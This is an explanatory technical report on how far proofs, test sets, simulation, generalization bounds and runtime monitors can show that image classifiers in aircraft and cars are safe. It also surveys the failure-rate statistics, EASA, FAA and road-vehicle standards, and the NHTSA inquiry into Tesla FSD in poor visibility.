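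2. Two networks that learned from huge numbers of web pictures, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion, score how typical each drawing looks.
3. The classifier receives the most typical drawing.

If $E$ is a score that is low for typical pictures and $t(x)$ is the picture $x$ after a change $t$, the final answer is

$$F(t^{*}(x)), \qquad t^{*} = \arg\min_{t \in T} E(t(x))$$

This can make any classifier invariant. If the program can reach the same set of candidates from a picture and from its rotated copy, it will pick the same candidate both times. The argument holds only for changes that can be undone, such as rotation. A change of viewpoint can't be undone, because the picture doesn't show what was out of sight. For example, a stop sign photographed from behind is a grey octagon, so TRELLIS would have to make up the front.

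On a cleaned-up part of Objaverse, FoCAL raised accuracy on the most difficult views from 12.0% to 62.0%. The starting figure shows how badly a modern classifier can do from unusual angles. On real frames from CO3D, the gain was 43.8 points when Singhal and colleagues used only frames for which the classifier had given the correct label a probability below 0.3, and 26.8 points when the cutoff was 0.5. A classifier does badly on such frames by definition, so almost any second attempt will look like an improvement, and the stricter cutoff shows the larger gain. The benefit over all the frames of a video is probably much smaller.

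The results without such selection are more modest. FoCAL added an average of 9.9 points for pictures with shifted colours and 4.1 for changes in contrast, though specialised colour correction still does better. On small photographs rotated in steps of 45 degrees, correcting the view with FoCAL worked about as well as ordinary rotation training (72.1% against 72%), and combining the two added little (73.2%).

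The correction takes time because the program has to draw and score every candidate. A search over continuous settings typically needs 50 to 100 candidates per picture, which would be hard to process for a camera running at thirty frames per second. The researchers suggest correcting only the pictures that need it, and in a first trial a simple check distinguished upright pictures from turned ones with 95% accuracy.

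A program that looks for the most typical rotation of a traffic sign could turn "keep right" into "keep left", since both look typical. The classifier would then be consistently wrong. The engineers would have to limit the rotations the program can use, as they do for a proof.

### Whether gains carry over

The table of linear probes shows that robustness to one kind of change poorly predicts robustness to another. DINOv2 is more robust to corrupted images than SigLIP 2, with a corruption score of 24.1 against 30.0 (lower is better), but it is 12 points worse on ObjectNet. PE-core and SigLIP 2 have identical scores on ImageNetV2 and almost identical scores on ImageNet, yet SigLIP 2's corruption score is about a third higher.

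Training aimed at one kind of change mostly helps with that kind. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, networks that other researchers had hardened against small pixel changes or image damage did poorly on images from searched viewpoints. This matters for the proofs in earlier sections because networks with high certified accuracy in small balls have had the same sort of hardening. Training on searched viewpoints raised accuracy by less than 2 points on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

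More data and larger networks help more broadly. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 on every test in the table, and the largest PE-core beats the smallest on all five of the ImageNet-style tests that *MoE-ViE* reports. But even a broad improvement can leave out particular objects. DINOv3 was generally the best encoder in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, but it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles, a weakness that its average score hides.

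## What failure rates test results can support

Suppose the engineers test their classifier on 10,000 pictures and it misreads 100. Its error rate on the test is 1%, but they want to know its error rate in use. The test can put limits on that rate if the test pictures are independent random draws from the pictures the classifier will receive in use. Few test sets meet this condition, but the calculation is simplest when they do, and most departures from it weaken the evidence.

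### Independent random pictures

If the true error rate is $p$, the number of errors in $n$ independent pictures follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses this distribution exactly. After $x$ errors, its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ errors or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $x$ errors or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

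$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025$$

If a classifier misclassifies 100 of 10,000 test pictures, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. The 95% means that if many teams drew their own test sets, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

If the classifier makes no errors, only the upper limit matters, and the engineers can spend the whole 5% on it. They look for the rate at which an error-free test would occur 5% of the time:

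$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. An error-free test on 3,000 pictures therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100 million takes about 300 million pictures, again with no errors. A computer could classify that many in a few days, but somebody also has to collect and label them. At five seconds per label, labelling alone would take one person about 200 working years.

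A single error raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, so the engineers would need about 470 million pictures. The classifier also has to be much better than required to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate were exactly one in 100 million, it would have only a 5% chance of classifying 300 million pictures without an error. For a 90% chance, its true error rate would have to be about 28 times lower.

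### Required failure rates

Safety standards for machines set limits in this range. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance for large aircraft, bases the permitted probability of a failure on its consequences. A catastrophic failure, which normally destroys the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the highest rates that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, allows at each of its four levels. They also give a figure of $10^{-8}$ per driving hour for road vehicles.

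| Requirement | Highest rate | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | $10^{-9}$ per hour | 3 billion hours |
| IEC 61508 level 4, continuous use | $10^{-8}$ per hour | 300 million hours |
| Aircraft, hazardous failure | $10^{-7}$ per hour | 30 million hours |
| IEC 61508 level 1, continuous use | $10^{-5}$ per hour | 300,000 hours |
| IEC 61508 level 4, occasional use | $10^{-4}$ per use | 30,000 uses |

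Three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years, but 30,000 uses is a realistic test. Whether testing can show that a system is safe enough therefore depends heavily on how often the system has to work. Regulators don't require developers to establish such failure rates for software by testing alone. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets developers use evidence of how rigorous the development process was.

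### Errors per picture and failures per hour

The standards mostly count failures per hour, while a test set gives errors per picture. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, convert one into the other. If a program receives $K$ inputs per hour and gives a wrong output with probability $p$ each time, its chance of at least one wrong output in $t$ hours is

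$$P = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx Ktp$$

In their example, a flight computer handles 10 inputs per second and must have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ over a 10-hour flight, so the error rate per input must be below $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$.

A car camera that takes 30 pictures per second produces 108,000 per hour. A classifier that processed all of them and misclassified one in 100 million would make a mistake about every 926 hours. To make only $10^{-8}$ mistakes per hour, it would need an error rate of about $9 \times 10^{-14}$ per picture.

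But a car can misread a picture without crashing. Suppose a car passes ten stop signs per hour, and its missed signs are allowed to cause at most $10^{-8}$ crashes per hour, or $10^{-9}$ crashes per sign. If only one missed sign in 100 leads to a crash, because the crossing road is usually empty, the car can miss one sign in ten million. If a digital map independently catches 99% of the signs that the camera system misses, the camera system can miss one sign in 100,000. An error-free test on 300,000 independently chosen signs would establish that rate, and such a test is large but possible. However, the engineers also need evidence for both factors of 100.

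### When backups fail together

The map helps that much only if it fails independently of the camera. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and also look unusual to the classifier, so both may fail on the same sign.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined this problem for programs that several teams write separately and that then vote on each output. With three versions that each fail with probability $p$, a majority fails with probability

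$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

provided the versions fail independently. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and one output per second, the probability of a failure in an hour is about $10^{-8}$. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about $10^{-2}$. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

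Ruling out such coincidences by testing is as hard as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. Yet a test lasting a century would have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly take this as support for independence.

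Combining several pictures of one sign has the same weakness. If the classifier misreads 1% of pictures at random, a majority vote over three pictures is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But if one sign in 10,000 carries a sticker that misleads the classifier from every angle, taking more pictures cannot bring the error rate per sign below that level. The engineers should therefore count each approach to a sign as one trial and record whether the whole system identified the sign in time. This measures the benefit of combining pictures without assuming how the errors in successive pictures are related.

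### Fixing mistakes and testing again

Engineers normally fix each mistake they find and carry on testing, so they could try to predict the failure rate by extrapolating from how fast it has fallen. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would reach the flight computer's target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

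Test results from before a network was retrained are an even weaker basis for estimating its failure rate afterwards, because adding pictures of one kind to the training data can change its answers on others. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that the statistical method described in IEC 61508 uses records of earlier operation only if the software has not changed at all.

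The conclusion that such rates can't be measured has held up fairly well. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case. Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, which makes only the lowest rates impossible to measure.

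### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to whole self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate equalled the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

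The number of miles required depends a good deal on the confidence level. Carmakers sometimes use 50% for components, according to Kalra and Paddock. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough.

Fleets have since grown far beyond their example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, it had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had. That is 55 fewer, which leaves three crashes. The exact 95% interval for the rate is about 0.002 to 0.03 such crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

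So driving can now establish that a fleet has fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, but not that its failure rate is as low as $10^{-8}$ per hour. That would take 300 million hours without a failure, and Waymo's total, at 25 miles per hour, is about 11 million. The crash figures also don't give the error rate of any image classifier, because a car has other sensors and many chances to recover from a misread image.

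Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who had revisited the problem with colleagues, calls this unrealistic, because nobody would put a car on the road without prior reasons to trust it. The researcher and colleagues combine those reasons with the miles driven. If engineers think a classifier is 90% likely to have an error rate of $10^{-9}$ and 10% likely to have one of $10^{-6}$, three million error-free pictures lower the probability of the worse rate from 10% to about 0.6%. If the worse rate were $10^{-7}$, the same pictures would lower its probability only to about 8%. The post warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

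### Video frames

Many test sets for driving consist of short video clips, and neighbouring frames look almost alike. If the classifier misreads a sign in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. With $m$ frames per clip and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors on two frames of the same clip, $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

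independent ones. For 10,000 frames in clips of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, that is $10{,}000/15.5$, or about 645. An observed error rate of 1% then has an interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.1%, instead of 0.8% to 1.2%. Recording at a higher frame rate barely helps, because with this correlation even an endless clip is worth only two independent frames.

The engineers can estimate the correlation when there are plenty of errors, but an error-free test, the kind they would most like to rely on, gives them nothing to estimate it from. Clips can also resemble each other. If a team recorded all its rain clips on two afternoons, the test provides little evidence about how the classifier performs in other rain, even if the car drove down many streets.

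### Repeated use and wrong labels

The binomial calculation also assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the classifier. Suppose engineers test 100 classifiers, each with a true error rate of 1%, on 10,000 pictures. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the one with the best score will make only about 75 errors, and it will look better than the others purely by chance.

If the team fixes its $k$ candidates in advance, it can allow for this by dividing the 5% among them. The limit after an error-free test becomes

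$$p \approx \frac{\ln(20k)}{n}$$

For 1,000 candidates the limit is $9.9/n$, only a little more than three times the limit for a single candidate. The limit rises further when each new version depends on earlier results. If the engineers learn from each test only whether a version beat the previous one, 20 tests can lead to about a million different final versions, and the limit is $16.9/n$. If they look at the misread pictures and train on similar ones, they learn too much for this formula to be useful.

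Reusing a test set may inflate scores only slightly in practice. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of reuse had inflated scores on ImageNet. But they were looking for differences of about a percentage point, which is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in 100 million. Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the final version on a fresh test set, but they need another one when they next retrain.

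Wrong labels can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, about ten pictures in a test of 10,000 can make a correct answer look like a mistake. These are easy to find by rechecking every picture on which the classifier and the label disagree. Pictures on which they agree on a wrong answer are much harder to find. An annotator and the classifier may both read a blurred "30" as "80", particularly if the same annotators labelled the training pictures.

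If rechecking a random sample of 3,000 agreements finds no errors, the rate of shared mistakes is below about 0.1%, but lowering that limit to one in 100 million would again take 300 million checks. The problem is partly avoidable for traffic signs because the car drives towards them, so a clear picture from 10 metres can supply the label for a blurred one from 100 metres.

### When conditions change

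A confidence interval applies only to the conditions under which the pictures were taken. For the German-trained network from the first section, 10,000 German pictures would give the error rate on German signs to within about 0.4 percentage points, but the network's accuracy was 8 points lower on Belgian signs.

Even a change in the mix of familiar conditions can alter the error rate. Suppose a test contains 9,900 daylight pictures with 50 errors and 100 dusk pictures with 10 errors. The overall error rate is 0.6%. If a tenth of the pictures in use are taken at dusk, and the error rate for each condition stays the same, the overall rate rises to about 1.45%.

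### Are image test sets samples at all?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this problem undermines nearly all image test sets. People who build these sets typically choose a list of classes, decide how many pictures each should have, and then find the pictures with search engines or take their own. Survey statisticians call this *quota sampling*. It isn't random, because some pictures in each class are much more likely to be included than others. Photographs on the web, for instance, tend to be sharp and well lit.

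Their argument rests on a formula for the average squared error of a measured accuracy:

$$\text{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures the classifier could ever receive, $n$ is the size of the test set and $\sigma^2$, which is at most 1/4, measures how much the classifier's correctness varies from picture to picture. The correlation $\rho$ is now between whether a picture is in the test set and whether the classifier gets it right. In a random sample, $E[\rho^2]$ is about $1/N$, which cancels the huge $N$ and leaves an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. If nobody knows how the pictures were selected, the best general limit on the squared error is about $\sigma^2$, so the measured accuracy could be off by 50 percentage points, however large the test set is. Nobody can work out $\rho$ from the test pictures alone.

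Goldman and Tsotsos illustrate this with a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists consider small. They conclude that the engineers would then need to test half of all possible pictures to get a typical error of 5 percentage points, the same as from 100 random pictures.

That example is misleading, because a correlation of 0.1 is impossible for a realistic test set. With 10,000 pictures out of $10^{20}$, the paper's own limit on the correlation is about $10^{-8}$. But a correlation of only $10^{-9}$ would be enough to shift the measured accuracy by 5 points, and nobody could rule out such a slight preference for easy pictures by inspecting how the pictures were collected.

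They are therefore right that a large test set doesn't by itself guarantee anything about accuracy in use. They cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. But the claim that test sets have "little statistical foundation" goes further than the evidence. Recht and colleagues' second ImageNet test changed the networks' scores by about 11 points but largely preserved their ranking, so a biased test set can still show which of two classifiers is better.

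Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead. This may reveal that a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them, but it doesn't produce a failure rate to compare with a standard.

### Sampling from use

The most direct reply is to draw a random sample. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this where such sampling is possible, as in a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. The result applies to the following year if the X-rays don't change much, and to a neighbouring hospital only if its X-rays follow the same distribution.

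A carmaker can do something similar with cars that people already drive. The classifier runs in the background without affecting the car, a program saves pictures at random moments, and people label them. The program must choose the moments without regard to the classifier's answers. For that fleet and period, drawing single pictures at random from millions of hours also removes the problem with neighbouring frames. The engineers still have to assume that next year's roads, cameras and weather will resemble this year's. Waymo's figures, for example, come from five city areas without much snow, so they are not evidence about driving in snow.

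### Reweighting and limited shifts

If a random sample isn't available, the engineers can correct the mix of an existing test set. They divide the pictures into groups, measure the error rate $e_h$ in each group and weight it by the group's share $w_h$ in use:

$$e_{\text{use}} = \sum_h w_h\, e_h$$

The 1.45% in the dusk example was calculated this way. Weather records and driving logs can supply the shares for rain or darkness, but probably not for half-peeled stickers. The method also assumes that the dusk pictures in the test are like dusk pictures in use, and pictures found with a search engine may not be. Small groups also make the result uncertain. Ten errors in 100 dusk pictures are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

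Other methods assume only that the conditions don't change too much. If no kind of picture is more than $r$ times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most $r$ times the test rate. In the dusk example $r$ is 10, which gives a limit of 6%, safe but far above the actual 1.45%. If the test contains no fog at all, no finite $r$ will do. The engineers can instead assume that at most a share $\delta$ of the pictures in use come from conditions the test left out, and count all of those as errors:

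$$e_{\text{use}} \le (1-\delta)\,e_{\text{test}} + \delta$$

Even if only one picture in a million is of a new kind, this limit can't go below one in a million.

Justifying $r$ or $\delta$ requires data from the new conditions. Peper and colleagues build this step into their guarantee for vision-based vehicles. They start with a prior belief about the new system's error rates, update it with fresh data and calculate the probability that the rates lie within the ranges they verified. A conventional statistical test would show only whether the new environment differs from the old one. Their result depends on the prior belief and on whether the runs that supplied the original ranges were independent.

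### Estimating rare failures in a simulator

A directed search can find camera poses that make the classifier fail without showing how often they occur. *Rare-event simulation* also concentrates on failures, but it accounts for each scene's probability, so it can estimate the failure rate.

Suppose the classifier fails only when the sun is low behind the sign and the camera is more than 60 degrees to the side, and that one picture in a million meets both conditions. If the engineers simulate 1,000 such pictures and the classifier misreads 20, the overall error rate is 2% of one in a million, or $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Ordinary random pictures would produce one error in every 50 million. In general, the program draws scene settings $s$ from a distribution $q$ that favours difficult scenes. It then weights each failure by the scene's probability under the real distribution $\pi$ divided by its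 probability under $q$, so that failures in scenes it draws too often count for less:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} [\,\text{failure at } s_i\,]\,\frac{\pi(s_i)}{q(s_i)}$$

If the engineers don't know which scenes are difficult, the program can approach them in stages, using the margin by which "stop sign" leads its closest rival:

1. Draw 1,000 scenes at random and keep the 100 with the lowest margins.
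2. Make small random changes to those scenes until there are 1,000 with margins no higher than the highest among the 100, in proportion to how often such scenes occur in use.
3. Keep the lowest 100 again, and repeat until the margins reach zero.

Each stage makes the event ten times rarer, so eight stages reach a probability of $10^{-8}$ with about 8,000 pictures instead of hundreds of millions.

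This works only if the simulator produces accurate pictures at the right frequencies. An error in how often low sun occurs changes the estimated failure rate in proportion. If failures also occur in a different kind of scene, such as one with a rare reflection, the program may never find it, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is missing. Checking that the simulator gets a rate of $10^{-8}$ right would require the road data that the engineers were trying to do without.

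### Generalization bounds

Learning theory seems to offer a way to avoid test sets altogether. A *generalization bound* limits a network's error rate on new pictures using only its results on the training pictures and some measure of how flexible the network is. For a family of $M$ possible networks and $n$ independent training pictures, a basic bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every network in the family:

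$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms, so $\ln M$ is about 22 million. With 40,000 training pictures, the square-root term adds more than 1,600 percentage points to the training error, which makes the bound useless. Reducing that term to one point would take about 110 billion pictures. A held-out test needs far fewer because the engineers choose the network before they see the test pictures, so $M$ is 1. With 10,000 test pictures, the added term is 1.2 points at 95% confidence.

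Researchers have found much tighter bounds for networks that are easy to compress or that tolerate small changes to their weights. Kaindl and Kramer hope to use such bounds to calculate how often a whole system will cause harm. They acknowledge that the bounds they surveyed were still orders of magnitude away from the measured error, though useful for choosing between networks. They also propose adding unusual cases to the training set whenever the bound is too high, but point out that this can break the bound's assumption that the training pictures and the pictures in use come from the same distribution.

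A perfect bound of this kind couldn't remove the need for data either. If one picture in 100 million shows a kind of scene that is missing from the training set, no calculation on the training pictures can rule out the possibility that the network misclassifies it. The training set would need about 300 million independent pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one such picture.

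## How safety standards combine proofs, tests and operating limits

A test set supports a failure rate only for the conditions it samples, so safety standards require developers to first list the conditions in which the system is meant to work. This list is called the *operational design domain*. For an aircraft's camera system, it might include certain runways, approaches within a few degrees of the normal path, daylight and dusk, and visibility above a stated distance. The developer then has to show that the system is safe enough inside the domain and that nobody will rely on it outside the domain. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from tests.

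### Dividing the domain into cells

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a nose camera. Its engineers choose five factors: the distance to the runway, the angle of the approach, the light, the weather and the runway's surface. They divide each factor into five levels. A *cell* is one combination of levels, such as 1 to 3 kilometres away, straight ahead, at dusk, in rain, over asphalt. There are $5^5 = 3{,}125$ cells. A sixth factor would raise the number to 15,625, and ten factors would give nearly ten million.

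The engineers collect pictures for each cell and report each cell's results separately. The invented results below are for nine cells that differ only in distance and weather. Each number is how many times the network missed the runway in 3,000 pictures.

| Distance | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 to 3 km | 0 | 4 | 410 |
| 3 to 5 km | 2 | 31 | 1,900 |

The overall miss rate is 8.7%, but 98% of the misses come from the two cells with distant fog. If every cell must have a miss rate below 1%, the engineers can remove those two cells from the domain, along with rain beyond 3 kilometres, and keep the other six. They could also retrain the network, but then they would have to test it again.

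The main difficulty is the number of pictures. To support the claim that the miss rate in one cell is below 0.1%, the engineers need about 3,000 independent pictures without a miss, so the full grid of 3,125 cells needs 9.4 million. Each approach passes through all five distance bands but supplies only about one independent picture per band, because successive frames look so alike. The grid therefore takes about 1.9 million approaches. Even then, if the true miss rate were exactly 0.1% everywhere, about 155 cells would pass by luck. To guard against that across all cells, the engineers need about 11,000 pictures per cell.

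Engineers can shrink the grid by dropping impossible cells, such as glare from a low sun at midnight. They can also choose cells that pair every level of each factor with every level of every other factor at least once. With five factors of five levels each, 25 well-chosen cells are enough, but they include only a fifth of the possible combinations of any three factors. If the network fails only when a low sun, a wet surface and a slanted approach coincide, there is an 80% chance that no test includes that combination. Covering every three-factor combination takes 125 cells.

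Even a full grid leaves gaps inside each cell, such as the distances between the tested ones.

Removing a cell from the domain also helps only if the crew or the aircraft can tell when the aircraft has entered it. Satellite navigation gives the distance, the clock gives a good idea of the light, and the airport reports the weather, but nobody reports a smear on the lens or glare on wet asphalt.

### What European aviation guidance asks for

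The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, dated March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. The agency expects developers to verify that the trained network is stable across its whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases. To test robustness, developers should use adverse conditions, such as snow and fog for computer vision, along with images from outside the domain and images designed to mislead the network.

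The test set must share no data with the training set. It should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate. If the developer changes the network or its training data because of the test results, the test set may no longer count as independent, and the developer may need a new one. EASA doesn't yet accept systems that continue to learn in use.

Formal proof is optional. EASA calls formal methods "promising" as evidence of robustness but says that, for now, they appear "limited to local evaluations". It also suggests a more modest use, in which a tool searches for counterexamples (inputs that fool the network) and the developer adds them to the training data.

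One objective asks developers to provide generalization bounds, the theorem-like limits on error described in the previous section. According to the guidance, these bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. Developers may instead obtain bounds by testing the network on a large separate test set.

The runway example shows how narrow an approval can be. According to the guidance, a function approved for one airport may need approval for another. The developer can reuse some of the earlier work but has to collect data that covers the differences in the domain and retest the trained model.

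Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, adds that the domain also has to guide how developers select and collect data. Regulators have not said which tools and methods to use to meet the objectives, so the manufacturer in the example would have to propose and defend its own five factors.

EASA is turning this guidance into rules. It is basing the work on the second issue of the concept paper, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In November 2025 the agency proposed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. That proposal was not on the agency's list of recent work in September 2026.

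In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper that extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to operations where the human user may be absent. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects, including robustness testing and performance monitoring within a declared operational domain. The summary doesn't mention formal proof.

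### Other aviation and road standards

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has started from individual applications rather than a general framework. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and plans but no technical requirements, so it doesn't require proofs. For a novel system, the FAA and the applicant can agree on what evidence is needed in a document called an issue paper.

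The US and European industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked together since 2019 on a process standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. For conventional aircraft software, the supplement DO-333 already lets developers use formal proofs as evidence in place of some tests. But those proofs show that software meets written requirements, and there are none for recognizing a runway.

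For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken, as when low sun (a *triggering condition*) blinds a working camera. Developers test known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones with methods such as long test drives. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which applies to AI in vehicles, developers assemble their evidence into a written safety argument. Neither standard requires formal proof, though a developer could include a proof as evidence.

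Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention formal proof. It also doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the Act leaves to their own safety laws. Regulators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

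None of the documents whose demands are described above makes a formal proof of a network a condition of approval. Researchers who build verifiers often describe the requirements differently. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for the approval of safety-critical systems, and Durand and colleagues write that regulated industries require them. These statements are too strong as a description of the documents, though one could argue that regulators should want such guarantees.

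### Formal methods on real components

In 2023, EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published *ForMuLA* ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance"). They tried verifiers on a network that uses a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last.

That task suits verification much better than runway detection does. The inputs are physical measurements with known ranges, so engineers can write useful properties in a line or two. For example, a little sensor noise should change the estimate only a little, and the estimated remaining life shouldn't rise when the signs of wear increase. Collins and EASA found that verifiers could provide evidence for such properties, but that large networks and wide input ranges remained difficult. The concept paper published a year later still described the methods as local.

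In a later trial on a vision component, the runway classifier described earlier, proofs covered 16% of the sampled pictures for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres. The example's distance band, from 1 to 3 kilometres, is 20,000 times as long as that movement. Durand and colleagues present the trial mainly as a way to reveal weaknesses to camera motion, which is close to the use that EASA suggests. A manufacturer could include such proofs in its application, but they wouldn't replace the tests in any cell.

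### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Some conditions are hard to recognise without examining the camera's pictures, so engineers add a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks each picture during use and raises an alarm if the network may not be able to handle it. The aircraft can then discard the network's output or hand over to the pilot. *CoDANN II*, a joint report by the Swiss company Daedalean and the regulator EASA, discusses such monitors for a camera system that detects other aircraft.

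Some monitors check the picture itself for blur or overexposure. Others compare the network's internal numbers with those that the training pictures produced, as the monitor for Audi's steering network did. The simplest kind uses the classifier's output. It computes a familiarity score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold $\tau$. One choice is the probability that the network gives to its winning class. Another combines the scores of all the classes:

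$$s(x) = \ln \sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)}$$

This score is high when at least one class has a high score. It tends to be low when the picture doesn't resemble any class.

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared a monitor based on the winning class with one based on all the scores. They used a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and set each monitor's threshold so that 95% of familiar photographs passed. They then showed the network six collections of other images, including textures and house numbers. The first monitor missed 51% of these on average, and the second missed 33%. Training the network further on a large set of unrelated pictures reduced the misses to about 3%.

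The improvement is impressive, but it was measured on house numbers, which look very different from the cats and lorries the network had learned. A runway in thin fog still looks much like a runway, so a monitor could do much worse on it. The figures also depend on accepting false alarms for 5% of familiar pictures, which at 30 pictures per second means an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. Engineers could require ten alarms in a row before the system reacts, but this adds a third of a second, during which an aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second travels 23 metres.

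The monitor's most important miss rate is its rate on pictures that the network gets wrong. Suppose one approach in 100 meets an unexpected fog bank, the network fails in 20% of those cases, and the monitor misses 30% of foggy pictures. If the monitor and the network fail independently, an undetected failure occurs in six approaches out of 10,000. But both use the same picture, so they may fail together, like the camera and the map in the previous section. If the monitor misses 90% of the cases in which the network fails, the figure triples to 18 out of 10,000.

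Engineers have to measure these rates by testing, because "unfamiliar", like "runway", has no precise definition in terms of pixels. A verifier could prove that an alarm sounds whenever some number crosses a limit, but not that the number crosses the limit whenever the network is about to fail. EASA likewise describes checking a detector on data from inside and outside the domain, with the details depending on the statistical significance required. If a monitor catches all of 300 independent unfamiliar pictures, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%, but only for the kinds of pictures included in the test.

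### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

A US investigation concerns a monitor that appears to have failed on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. It relies entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead. In the United States, carmakers themselves declare that their cars meet federal standards, so the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), usually examines such a system only after it is on sale.

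When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine such crashes, with one death and one injury.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust or fog. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

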